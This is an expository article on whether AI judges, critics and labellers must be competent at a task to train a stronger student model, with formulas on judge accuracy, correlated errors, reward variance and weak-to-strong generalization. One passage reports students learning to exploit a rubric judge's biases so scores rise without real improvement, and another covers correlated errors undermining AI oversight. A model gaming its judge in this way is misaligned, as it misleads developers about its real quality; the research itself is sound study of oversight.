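# Whether a feedback model must be competent at a skill to improve it in others

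## What feedback models do and what competence means

A feedback model is an AI model whose scores, labels or comments developers use to improve the work of another model, called the student. Both are normally large language models, programs that write text one short piece (a token) at a time. They gain their abilities through training, in which an algorithm adjusts a very large set of internal numbers, the weights, to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. In the early 2020s, the feedback for the last stages of training came mostly from people, who compared or corrected the student's answers. Other models now do much of that work, partly because they are cheaper. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that a model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

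The feedback model can be larger than the student, smaller, or a copy of it. It is not settled how good the feedback model must be at a skill before a student can learn that skill from it. The answer affects the cost of feedback, since larger models can cost much more to run. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) estimated that grading a thousand answers to medical questions costs $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from Anthropic, and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model with downloadable weights.

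### The forms that feedback takes

Suppose a student model has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Its function sorts the list and returns the middle element. It returns the correct median, 2, for the list 1, 2, 3, but returns 3 for 1, 2, 3, 4, which is wrong. A list with an even number of items has no single middle element, so the usual convention is to average the middle two, which gives 2.5.

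A feedback model can supply a label, a short answer for the student to copy. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, it answers 2.5, and supervised fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights until the student tends to give that answer too. In experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model is trained on a weaker model's labels and ends up more accurate than the weaker model. A feedback model can also supply a demonstration, a whole piece of work (here, a correct function) that the student learns to imitate token by token.

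A judge returns a verdict, a score or a preference, such as "four out of ten" or "the second of these two functions is better". Training then makes the student's better-scoring answers more likely, using only answers the student wrote itself. A critic returns written comments, such as "this fails when the list has an even number of items". The student revises its function with the comment in view, and fine-tuning on the revised version teaches it to write that version without needing the comment. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that keeps only comments that are relevant and lead to a correct revision, then trains the student, without the comment, to match the token probabilities it produces when it can see the comment.

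### Reinforcement learning from AI feedback

Most uses of judges in training are in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The student produces answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the student's weights to make higher-reward answers more likely. Sometimes an ordinary program can compute the reward. If the student writes a median function, for example, a program can run it on fifty lists with known medians and count the correct results, so no competent judge is needed. Essays, medical advice and summaries can't be checked this way.

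In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the field, reduces the move to AI feedback to one substitution. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that a model prefers the first, $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, replaces the probability that a person does, $P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. Any bias that makes the two probabilities differ can then distort what the student learns.

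In the standard procedure of Lee and colleagues, the judge reads a text and two candidate summaries and picks the better one. The experimenters record the probabilities that the judge assigns to the tokens "1" and "2", which gives a graded preference, such as 0.6 against 0.4, rather than just a winner. Judges tend to favour an answer for its place in the prompt, so the experimenters show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results. A separate reward model learns to predict these preferences and scores the student's answers during reinforcement learning. In a direct version without the reward model, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the mean of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each and rescaled to between −1 and 1.

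*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name "RL from AI feedback". The goal was an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why, and the method uses both critiques and preferences. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer using a written principle, and revises it, often several times. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the final revisions. In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, a model picks the one that better fits a principle, and those choices train the preference model that supplies the reward. People still labelled which answers were helpful, but their only contribution on harmlessness was about ten principles.

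Much current work gives the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In the scheme that Plesner and colleagues use for medical answers, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the met criteria divided by the sum of all the positive weights. A rubric for a median function might give 5 points for handling odd-length lists, 5 for handling even-length lists, and −2 for reordering the user's original list. A function that handles only odd lengths and reorders the list gets a reward of (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3. If the judge wrongly marks the even-length criterion as met, the reward rises to 0.8.

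Whether that error matters depends on how the judge scores the student's other answers to the same prompt, because widely used training algorithms compare each reward with the average for those answers. If the judge overrates every answer by the same amount, the excess cancels out, but if it ranks the faulty function above a sound one, it trains the student toward the faulty one.

### Solving, judging, diagnosing and repairing

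A feedback giver can be "competent at the skill" in at least four senses: solving the task, judging whether an answer is right or which of two is better, diagnosing the fault in an answer, and repairing, which means saying how to fix the fault. Its solving competence is how often it gets the task right when working alone.

The last three closely match a model of how people revise prose that John Hayes, Linda Flower and colleagues published in 1987, based on recordings of writers thinking aloud as they worked. *Revision* (Guislain, 1988) describes the model's steps. The reviser reads the text, detects a problem, and may or may not diagnose it. The reviser then ignores the problem, puts it off, looks for more information, rewrites the passage, or uses the diagnosis to revise it. *Understanding the Effects of Receiving Peer Feedback for Text Revision* (Patchan and Schunn, 2016) applies the same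 steps to comments on other people's drafts. It treats diagnosis as a matter of degree, ranging from knowing only that something does not sound right to knowing where the problem is and what causes it, which often suggests a solution.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A bookkeeper who cannot program runs a median function on four invoices and sees a figure that is plainly not the median. She can judge that the function is wrong without being able to write a correct one. After trying a few more lists, she notices that it fails whenever the number of invoices is even, which is a good diagnosis, but she still cannot write the line of code that would fix it. An experienced programmer might never find the fault, but fix the problem by deleting the function and writing a new one.

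Becker's *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes* describes an experiment by Flower and colleagues in which expert writers detected only 58 per cent of the problems that the researchers had planted in a letter, yet removed 91 per cent of them when revising it. Rewriting a sentence can remove problems that the reviser never detected. This improves the text, but as feedback it is only a demonstration, and the original author still has to work out what was wrong.

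Skill at solving problems also doesn't guarantee skill at diagnosing them. Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter had ninety children in the fourth, sixth and eighth grades evaluate their own sentences as they wrote. According to Guislain, most of the children's evaluations were appropriate, but only the eighth-graders, on average, gave appropriate reasons for them. Scardamalia and Bereiter thought a person could become a fluent and prolific writer without ever getting good at diagnosing problems in a text. Likewise, a programmer who routinely writes correct median functions may approve a colleague's faulty one.

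Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made nearly the same division for language models in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained models jointly on separate tasks: answering a question, judging whether an answer contains a flaw, describing a flaw, judging whether a description of a flaw is valid, and writing a better answer. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but there was no clear trend of their critiquing catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad. The researchers inferred that even large models have relevant knowledge they do not put into words. A difference in what two models know cannot explain the gap, because the same model did every task.

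The ability a feedback model needs depends on the kind of feedback it gives. It needs to solve the task to provide labels or demonstrations, and to judge answers to provide scores or preferences. To write critiques, it needs to identify what is wrong with an answer and sometimes fix it. A model that can't provide useful demonstrations could therefore still be an adequate judge.

Overall strength also hides differences in what a feedback giver is good at. A statistician who programs badly may review the median function better than a stronger programmer who has forgotten the rule for even-length lists, because the programmer would have made the same mistake as the student. A judge and a student have correlated errors when they tend to make the same mistakes on the same items. In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) expect this to be typical of models that share training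 data, and they show that when two judges have equal solving competence, the one whose mistakes coincide more often with the student's is the worse judge. Being weaker than the student is therefore a separate property from having different strengths, and an experiment that pairs a small model with a large one from the same family mostly tests the effect of being weaker.

### Drawing out an ability or adding one

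Suppose the critic's only comment on a median function is "check lists of even length". A student that has already learned the convention of averaging the two middle values will fix its function at once. This is elicitation, meaning that the feedback brings out an ability the student already has. A student that hasn't learned the convention gains little from the hint, because it needs the convention itself, which a critic can't supply if it hasn't learned it either.

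Jin and colleagues write about helping a strong model make better use of its own knowledge, which is elicitation. The gap between a model's first attempt and its best of many roughly indicates how much there is to elicit. In their tests, Phi-4-14B, a mid-sized Microsoft model, correctly answered 50.5 per cent of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, on the first try, and 83.8 per cent at least once in sixteen tries. The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so luck accounts for some of that rise, and a free-form task would give a cleaner measure. Still, a judge that could pick out the right attempt would have many correct answers to work with, and it would not have to teach the student any science.

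Scores and preferences tend to elicit abilities the student already has, because they can only reward answers the student itself produces. A demonstration can contain something the student would never have written. This distinction becomes less clear over a long training run, because many small steps, each rewarding the best of what the student can already do, may lead to work that the starting model would almost never have produced.

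### The strict view and the permissive view

Chen and colleagues base the strict view on the idea that "to grade, one must first be able to answer". Their concern is reference-free judging, in which the judge has no known correct answer, rubric or test to compare against. They argue that such a judge can get the information for its verdict only from its own attempt at the problem. In effect, it solves the task again and checks whether the student's answer agrees with its own. If it believes that the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 3, it will pass the faulty function and fail a correct one. On this account, a judge's ability to solve a task limits its ability to evaluate answers, and a judge that can do no better than guess at the task also grades at random.

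Chen and colleagues restrict the claim to tasks with a single right answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. They accept that when an easy local check is enough, such as checking the units of a physical quantity or one step of a proof, checking is easier than solving and their model underestimates the judge's ability. Bai and colleagues hold a looser version of the strict view. They expect AI supervision to keep working on more powerful systems only if the supervisor's capability grows in proportion to theirs and the supervisor stays aligned with human intentions.

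The permissive view starts from the observation that people can recognise a good novel without being able to write one. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, argue that the same holds within a single model. To write a good story, a model has to search an enormous space of possible stories, while to judge one it only has to boil a finished text down to a rating. The median function offers a small analogue. Its author has to get every list right, and a reader can reject it on the strength of one list that fails. (Approving it is harder, since the reader then has to rule out all such lists.)

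They also make the idea testable by defining a generation-verification gap. A model has one if the answer it picks as best from several of its own attempts is better, on average, than a single attempt. In short fiction, the gap appeared with as few as two attempts, widened with more, and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) than for one with 4 billion. These results treat the quality judgments of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, as correct. A model that ranks stories only slightly better than chance would meet the definition, but the gap was large enough to train on. After a student was trained with a frozen copy of the 4-billion-parameter model as judge, human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time.

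Results with AI preference labels support the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues trained a student model to write summaries, using a judge of the student's own size. People preferred its summaries 68 per cent of the time to those of a baseline model that had only been fine-tuned on example summaries. With a large judge, the figure was 71 per cent. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, judges that made fewer mistakes often did not train better students, and the small Gemma 4 26B produced some of the best students.

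Some results are also hard to explain on the permissive view. Qwen3 8B, which was also one of the students, agreed with the reference judges about as well as Gemma 4 26B did on hard medical questions, but training on its verdicts left the student worse than no training. Plesner and colleagues do not establish why. Motwani and colleagues found that with a fixed rubric the student's scores kept rising after its stories stopped improving, because it had learned to exploit the judge's biases. They had to keep adding criteria to maintain the gains. Recognising the better of two attempts may be easy at first, but much harder once training has selected attempts for high scores from the judge.

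Jin and colleagues require even less of a critic. It need not solve the task or judge the answer, as long as it points the student in a direction that does not mislead. "Check the boundary cases" is sound advice about almost any function, and a critic can give it without knowing anything about medians. But Jin and colleagues also found that misleading comments could leave the student worse off than no comment, and a critic that cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one will sometimes tell a student to fix a function that already works.

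## Mathematical models of a judge that cannot reliably solve the task

Chen and colleagues turned the strict view into a formula for how well a judge can grade when it has only its own attempt at the question to go on. The formula sets a weaker requirement than the strict view does. The judge has to do better than guessing, but the student's ability is not part of the formula, so a judge can be useful to a student that solves many more problems than the judge does.

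### A judge that grades by solving

Take a question with $k$ possible answers, only one of them right. The student gives an answer, and a judge with no answer key approves or rejects it. Chen and colleagues assume that:

1. The judge works out its own answer, independently of the student's, and is right with probability $c$, its competence.
2. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to have picked any of the $k-1$ wrong answers.
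3. The judge approves the student's answer if it matches its own, and otherwise rejects it.

If the student's answer is right, the judge approves it only when the judge also got the question right, which has probability $c$. If the student's answer is wrong, the judge approves it only when the judge chose the same wrong answer. The judge is wrong with probability $1-c$, and its errors are spread evenly over the $k-1$ wrong answers, so a false approval has probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$.

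Discriminability (AUC) is the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half. For a judge that only approves or rejects, it equals one half plus half the difference between the two approval rates:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)$$

Putting the terms over a common denominator gives

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}$$

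The AUC is above 0.5 only if $c$ is greater than $1/k$, the accuracy of blind guessing. With four options, a judge with 25 per cent accuracy has an AUC of 0.5, and one with 40 per cent accuracy has an AUC of 0.6. As the number of possible answers grows, the threshold falls towards zero and the AUC approaches $(1+c)/2$, because two models that both get a free-text question wrong seldom write the same wrong answer. A judge that solves one such question in ten would have an AUC of 0.55.

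Real judges can be worse or better at grading than these assumptions imply. *S2J* (2025) reports that models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve, so they do not simply match answers as the third assumption requires. Chen and colleagues prove that random noise in the scores moves the AUC towards 0.5 but never past it. The student's working may also lead the judge to an answer it would not have found alone, making it more competent when grading than when solving. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the AUC did fall to about 0.5 on mathematics questions where the judge was barely better than guessing. The formula does not extend to open-ended writing, where $k$ has no natural value.

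Chen and colleagues also warn about measuring AUC over a mixture of easy and hard questions, and recommend comparing right and wrong answers to the same question instead. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the student gets 90 per cent of the easy ones right and 30 per cent of the hard ones. A judge that approves every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one will approve 75 per cent of the right answers and 12.5 per cent of the wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.81. But its AUC on any single question is 0.5, so it would teach the student nothing in reinforcement learning that compares answers to the same prompt.

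### Filtering a student's answers

A developer can use a judge to choose training data. The student answers many questions, the judge approves some of the answers, and the developer fine-tunes the student on only those.

Suppose the student is right 70 per cent of the time and the judge 40 per cent, on questions with four options. By the formulas above, the judge approves 40 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it approves 28 of the 70 right ones and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. So 28 of the 34 approved answers, or 82 per cent, are right, although the judge is much worse at the task than the student. If the developer had used the judge's own answers as labels, only 40 per cent would have been right.

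Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the ratio of the two approval rates. That ratio is 2 here, so odds of 7 to 3 become 14 to 3. The calculation does not require the judge to be right more often than the student, or even more than half the time.

The judge rejects 42 right answers along with 24 wrong ones, so nearly two thirds of what it rejects is correct. The right answers it keeps all come from questions the judge also got right, so the training set lacks correct answers to problems that only the student can solve. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) raises this concern about programs that developers filter with model-written tests, since a correct but complex program may fail tests written by a model that did not foresee it. Whether retraining on the filtered set helps depends on more than the set's accuracy. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data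 Verification* (2025) works out the conditions for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, and finds that they involve the amount of data as well as the filter's bias and selectivity.

### Correlated errors

The 82 per cent depends on the judge spreading its mistakes evenly. If the judge tends to make the student's mistakes, it approves more wrong answers. Write $\rho$ for the share of the student's wrong answers that the judge approves. Chen and colleagues show that the AUC is then

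$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + c - \rho}{2}$$

The table keeps the judge's competence at 40 per cent and the student's accuracy at 70 per cent, and varies how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It assumes the judge does equally well on the questions the student gets right and those the student gets wrong.

| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Wrong answers approved ($\rho$) | AUC | Approved answers that are right |
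|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (chance) | 20% | 0.60 | 82% |
| 60% | 36% | 0.52 | 72% |
| 67% | 40% | 0.50 | 70% |
| 83% | 50% | 0.45 | 65% |

When $\rho$ is 40 per cent, the judge approves right and wrong answers equally often, so filtering does not improve the answers. At 50 per cent, the filtered answers are worse than the unfiltered ones, even though the judge is no worse at solving the problems. In the formula, a one-point rise in $\rho$ lowers the AUC by as much as a one-point rise in competence raises it. Replacing the judge with one that is right 50 per cent of the time therefore lowers the AUC, to 0.575, if $\rho$ also rises from 20 to 35 per cent.

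The 60 per cent row is close to what language models do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with one third by chance. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure for 349 models was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

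Kim and colleagues then graded each model against another model's answers, which is exactly the latent-solver procedure. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves because they counted shared mistakes as correct, and underrated stronger ones because they rejected right answers they had missed. A weak judge therefore measures a stronger student's ability poorly. In the example above, it approves 34 per cent of the answers from a student that gets 70 per cent right. It can still be usable as a filter, because filtering only requires the two approval rates to differ.

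Simple agreement is a bad measure of shared error, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for this:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

The expected agreement is how much two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. A value of zero means the models agree no more than they would by chance.

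Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from other models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent to 41 per cent). The judges were free to reason about the answers, so mechanical matching alone does not explain the bias. Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve.

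Buying a better judge or adding another may therefore help less than you would expect from its accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with judges of a different design at grading by rubric, and found that they tended to err in the same places. Moving up to each vendor's more expensive models did not remove the correlation between their errors.

In an extreme case, the judge is a copy of the student and always gives the student's answer. It approves every answer, so its AUC is 0.5 no matter how competent it is.

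### From a filter to a reward

In reinforcement learning the judge's verdicts act on the student again and again. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled this for a judge that rewards right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0 but sometimes errs. Their central quantity is $J$, the share of right answers that the judge approves minus the share of wrong answers that it approves. For the latent solver this is $c - \rho$. If $w$ is the share of the student's answers that are wrong, then in the simplest version

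$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of $J$ settles the direction. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, and when it is negative, they take over. A noisier judge slows the process without changing where it ends. The judge in the filtering example has $J = 0.2$, and at 70 per cent accuracy it would improve the student about a fifth as fast as a perfect judge. The equation also has a limit that no judge can remove. If the student never produces a right answer, $w$ is 1, the right-hand side is zero and learning never starts.

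Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python and flipped some of the rewards at random. As predicted, the model's accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of $J$. Random flips are the favourable case, because a judge's mistakes are often systematic.

Suppose the judge in the example always gives the same answer to the same question, and that answer is right for 40 per cent of the questions. Only the judge's answer earns a reward. If the student sometimes produces that answer, enough training will teach it to copy the judge, and its accuracy on these questions will fall from 70 to 40 per cent. Suppose instead that the judge solves each question afresh each time, is right on 40 per cent of its attempts at every question, and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong answers. The right answer then earns a reward 40 per cent of the time and each wrong answer only 20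 per cent of the time, so the same training pushes the student towards the right answer on every question. The two judges have the same competence and the same average AUC, and they filter a single batch of answers equally well.

A positive average $J$ therefore guarantees little if $J$ is negative on some kinds of question. A judge that takes the upper of the two middle values as the median will teach that rule for even-length lists, however well it marks everything else. Whether a student can overcome such consistent errors depends on how it generalises from the rest of its training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction on real sets of programming tests that had a positive $J$ but let some wrong programs through. In two of the families it examined, wrong programs that passed the tests did not take over, as the theory predicts, but they did not die out either, even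 when training ran twice as long. It concludes that averages are too coarse for checking a reward.

When scores are graded, a more accurate judge can teach more slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a reward's accuracy, or how often it ranks two answers in the right order, from its variance, or how widely it spreads the scores of the answers a particular student is likely to write.

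Suppose a judge uses most of a scale from 0 to 1 to separate gibberish from sensible prose. It scores three sensible answers, listed from best to worst, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89. A second judge scores the same answers 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, reversing the two worst. The first judge ranks all three correctly, but the variance of its scores is about 0.00007, against 0.13 for the second. Training acts on the differences between rewards, so the first judge's scores hardly change the student's weights.

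Razin and colleagues prove that as the variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. The variances above differ by a factor of 1,900, so this lower bound is about twelve times as long for the accurate judge, other things being equal. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that for any starting student there is a perfectly accurate reward from which the student learns arbitrarily slowly, and an almost wholly inaccurate one from which it learns fast. The inaccurate reward gets most of the ranking wrong but scores one good answer far above the rest.

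They tested this on a student with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for the truth. One of the training rewards preserved the true ranking of every pair of answers but squeezed the scores together. The student improved more slowly with it than with less accurate rewards, which correctly ranked 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the student's own answers. After one pass through the data, the student's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the student's own answers. The correlation was strongest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of rewards, one of them built to be accurate and uninformative, so the negative correlation may not hold in general.

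Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the imperfect rewards, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall as the student learned to exploit errors in the rewards. Accuracy also matters more when a judge only picks the best of several finished answers, because a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for that task. Since the variance of a judge's scores depends on what the student is likely to write, a judge that separates a beginner's answers well may give an expert's answers nearly equal scores. In the experiments with public reward models, the best model differed from student to student.

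*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies ranking errors by the harm they do in training. Some are harmless, and some help. Accuracy weighted by the harm each error does usually predicted the trained model's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the prediction was sometimes still weak.

### When a critic's comments do more good than harm

A mistaken rejection costs a filter one training example, but a mistaken criticism costs a right answer if the student acts on it.

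Let $p$ be the student's accuracy before it reads the comments. The fix rate $f$ is the share of its wrong answers that revision turns right, and the break rate $b$ is the share of its right answers that revision turns wrong. Accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)f - pb$$

so revision helps only if

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Feedback raises the accuracy of a student that is right 90 per cent of the time only if the fix rate (the share of wrong answers it corrects) is more than nine times the break rate (the share of right answers it spoils). With a fix rate of 0.3, a break rate of 0.02 raises accuracy to 91.2 per cent, and a break rate of 0.05 lowers it to 88.5 per cent. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the required ratio rises steeply with accuracy, from 3 for a student at 75 per cent to 19 for one at 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, comments that spoil more than one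 right answer in nineteen do net harm even if they repair every wrong one.

In one of Reitich's experiments, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again after reading another model's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 got 83.8 per cent right alone. After reading solutions from Mistral, a weaker model on these problems, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4 per cent. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and lost 10 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 per cent. A worked solution is a demonstration rather than a comment, but any revision raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils.

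A student's starting accuracy can matter more than the quality of its revisions. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how models change their answers when a prompt tells them to reconsider, with no outside help. Llama-3.1-70B began with 89 per cent of a set of yes-or-no reading questions right. It fixed 35.0 per cent of its wrong answers and broke 5.4 per cent of its right ones, which lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points. On grade-school maths problems, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B fixed the same share of its wrong answers and broke 19.1 per cent of its right ones, but its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because it started with only 17 per cent right and had few right answers to lose.

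Fix rates may also fall as students improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62 per cent of errors by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, were calculation mistakes, compared with 22 per cent for a stronger DeepSeek model. A larger share of the stronger model's errors came from setting up the problem wrongly, and it corrected a smaller share of its errors when asked to look again. If this holds generally, a better student needs a higher ratio of fixes to breaks from the critic, but its errors are harder for the critic to fix.

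The condition still applies when the revision is repeated. If the fix rate $f$ and the break rate $b$ stay constant, accuracy moves towards $f/(f+b)$ in each round, whatever the starting point. With a fix rate of 0.3 and a break rate of 0.05, this limit is 85.7 per cent, so a student that starts at 90 per cent gets a little worse every round. Lowering the break rate to 0.02 raises the limit to 93.8 per cent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive a formula of this form for models that revise their own answers over many rounds.

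The latent solver that made a good filter would make a poor critic, because 64 per cent of the answers it rejects in the example are right. If the critic says only "this is wrong", the student gains only if the student is at least 1.75 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. A strong student might manage that by rechecking its work and ignoring unfounded complaints, but it would then be doing much of the judging itself.

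### Checking without solving

The latent solver has all of these limits because it must find the answer itself. For some tasks, a judge can instead test an answer directly, and the strict view is false for those tasks.

In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a claimed product $C$ of two matrices (square grids of numbers), $A$ and $B$. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ multiplications. Freivalds's checker picks a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. This requires multiplying a matrix by a column three times, which takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, and the checker never computes $AB$.

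For example, let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 6 \\ 10 & 13 \end{pmatrix}$$

The true product has 12 in the bottom right corner, so $C$ is wrong. Suppose the checker draws $r = (1, 1)$. Then $Br = (2, 4)$ and $A(Br) = (10, 22)$, but $Cr = (10, 23)$. These differ, so $C$ must be wrong. The draw $(0, 1)$ also reveals the error, giving $(6, 12)$ against $(6, 13)$. The draws $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$ miss it because they multiply the faulty column of $C$ by zero, so $C$ passes a single test half the time.

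*Lecture 13* (Rao, 2023) proves that one half is also the highest probability of passing a wrong product for matrices of any size. If $C$ is wrong, then $AB - C$ has at least one entry that is not zero. Once all the other entries of $r$ are fixed, at most one value of the entry that multiplies it can make the error cancel out, and the checker picks that value with probability at most one half. Twenty independent tests therefore let a wrong product through less than once in a million times, while a correct product always passes.

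The test saves no work on a 2 by 2 matrix. For $n = 1{,}000$, twenty tests take about 60 million multiplications, while multiplying the matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion. Faster methods exist, but the best known bound grows as about $n^{2.37}$, according to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025), so the test still takes less work for large matrices.

A checker that can only multiply a matrix by a column might never produce a correct product of two large matrices. Its solving competence would then be zero, and because there are vastly many possible answers, the latent-solver formula would give it an AUC of 0.5. Its actual AUC is at least 0.75 after one test and almost 1 after twenty. The checker still needs some skill, but an easier one than the task demands.

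Checks like this also discard fewer of the student's answers for the same accuracy. If the student is right 70 per cent of the time, one round of a test that passes every right answer and half the wrong ones keeps 85 answers in 100, and 82 per cent of those are right. The judge with 40 per cent competence reached the same accuracy but kept only 34 answers in 100. A critic that comments only on answers that fail such a test never comments on a right answer, so its break rate is zero and it cannot lower the student's accuracy.

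Finding and correcting an error can also take little computation. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (Gasieniec et al., 2016) gives a method that corrects a matrix product with one wrong entry in time proportional to $n^2$, again without computing the whole product. The running time grows with the number of errors, so the method suits a student whose answer is nearly right.

Many practical tasks have direct checks. You can test a solution to an equation by substituting it, and the factors of a large number by multiplying them. In a logic puzzle from Rao's notes, the solver has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, while a checker only has to plug them in. A program can verify a mathematical proof line by line if it is written in a formal language. A school can check a timetable for clashes without being able to draw one up, although confirming that no shorter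 timetable exists may be as hard as finding the best one. Software tests are weaker because they cover only the cases that someone thought to include.

Checking an answer directly does not always take less work than computing it. *Maverick* (2026), which uses Freivalds' test to verify language models' computations, notes that for a matrix times a single column, the test takes about as much work as computing the answer.

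A judge can check essays, medical advice and long-range forecasts only partially, if at all. For example, it can reject a summary whose figures don't appear in the original, or advice that recommends a dose outside the usual range. Such checks rarely reject good answers, so they suit a critic well. But a summary can pass by quoting the right figures and still draw the wrong conclusion.

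## Theory of how a student can outgrow its supervisor's errors

A direct check lets a feedback model judge answers that it could not have produced. A supervisor, which is a feedback model that supplies labels, lacks this advantage because its labels are its own answers, including the mistakes. A student trained on those labels can still become more accurate than they are, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization that Collin Burns and colleagues found in language models in 2023. Theories of the effect differ, but in each of them something keeps the student from copying its supervisor exactly, and it blocks a larger share of the errors than of the correct answers.

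### Errors the student cannot represent

Suppose a supervisor answers a numerical question worded two ways. The right answer is 4, but the supervisor answers 3 to the first wording and 7 to the second. The student treats the two wordings as the same question, so it must give both the same answer. If training minimises the squared difference from the supervisor's labels, that answer will be their average, 5.

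The supervisor's errors on the two wordings are 1 and 3, so its mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2, or 5. The student, which was trained without any correct labels, is off by 1 on both, so its mean squared error is 1, four fifths lower than the supervisor's.

The example can be drawn as a graph, with the answer to the first wording on the horizontal axis and the answer to the second on the vertical axis. The truth is the point (4, 4) and the supervisor is at (3, 7). The student can only reach points on the diagonal line where the two answers are equal, and training takes it to the point on that line nearest to the supervisor, which is (5, 5). The line from the supervisor to the student meets the diagonal at a right angle, so the three points form a right-angled triangle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the supervisor's mean squared error, 5, is the sum of the student's mean squared error, 1, and the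 misfit, which is the mean squared difference between the student and the supervisor, 4.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version. Let $f$ be the true function, $g$ the supervisor's function and $s$ the function the student learns from $g$, and let $d$ be the mean squared difference between two functions over the data. Then

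$$d(s,f) \le d(g,f) - d(s,g)$$

The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set.
2. The true function is in the set.
3. Training finds the function in the set that fits the supervisor's labels best.

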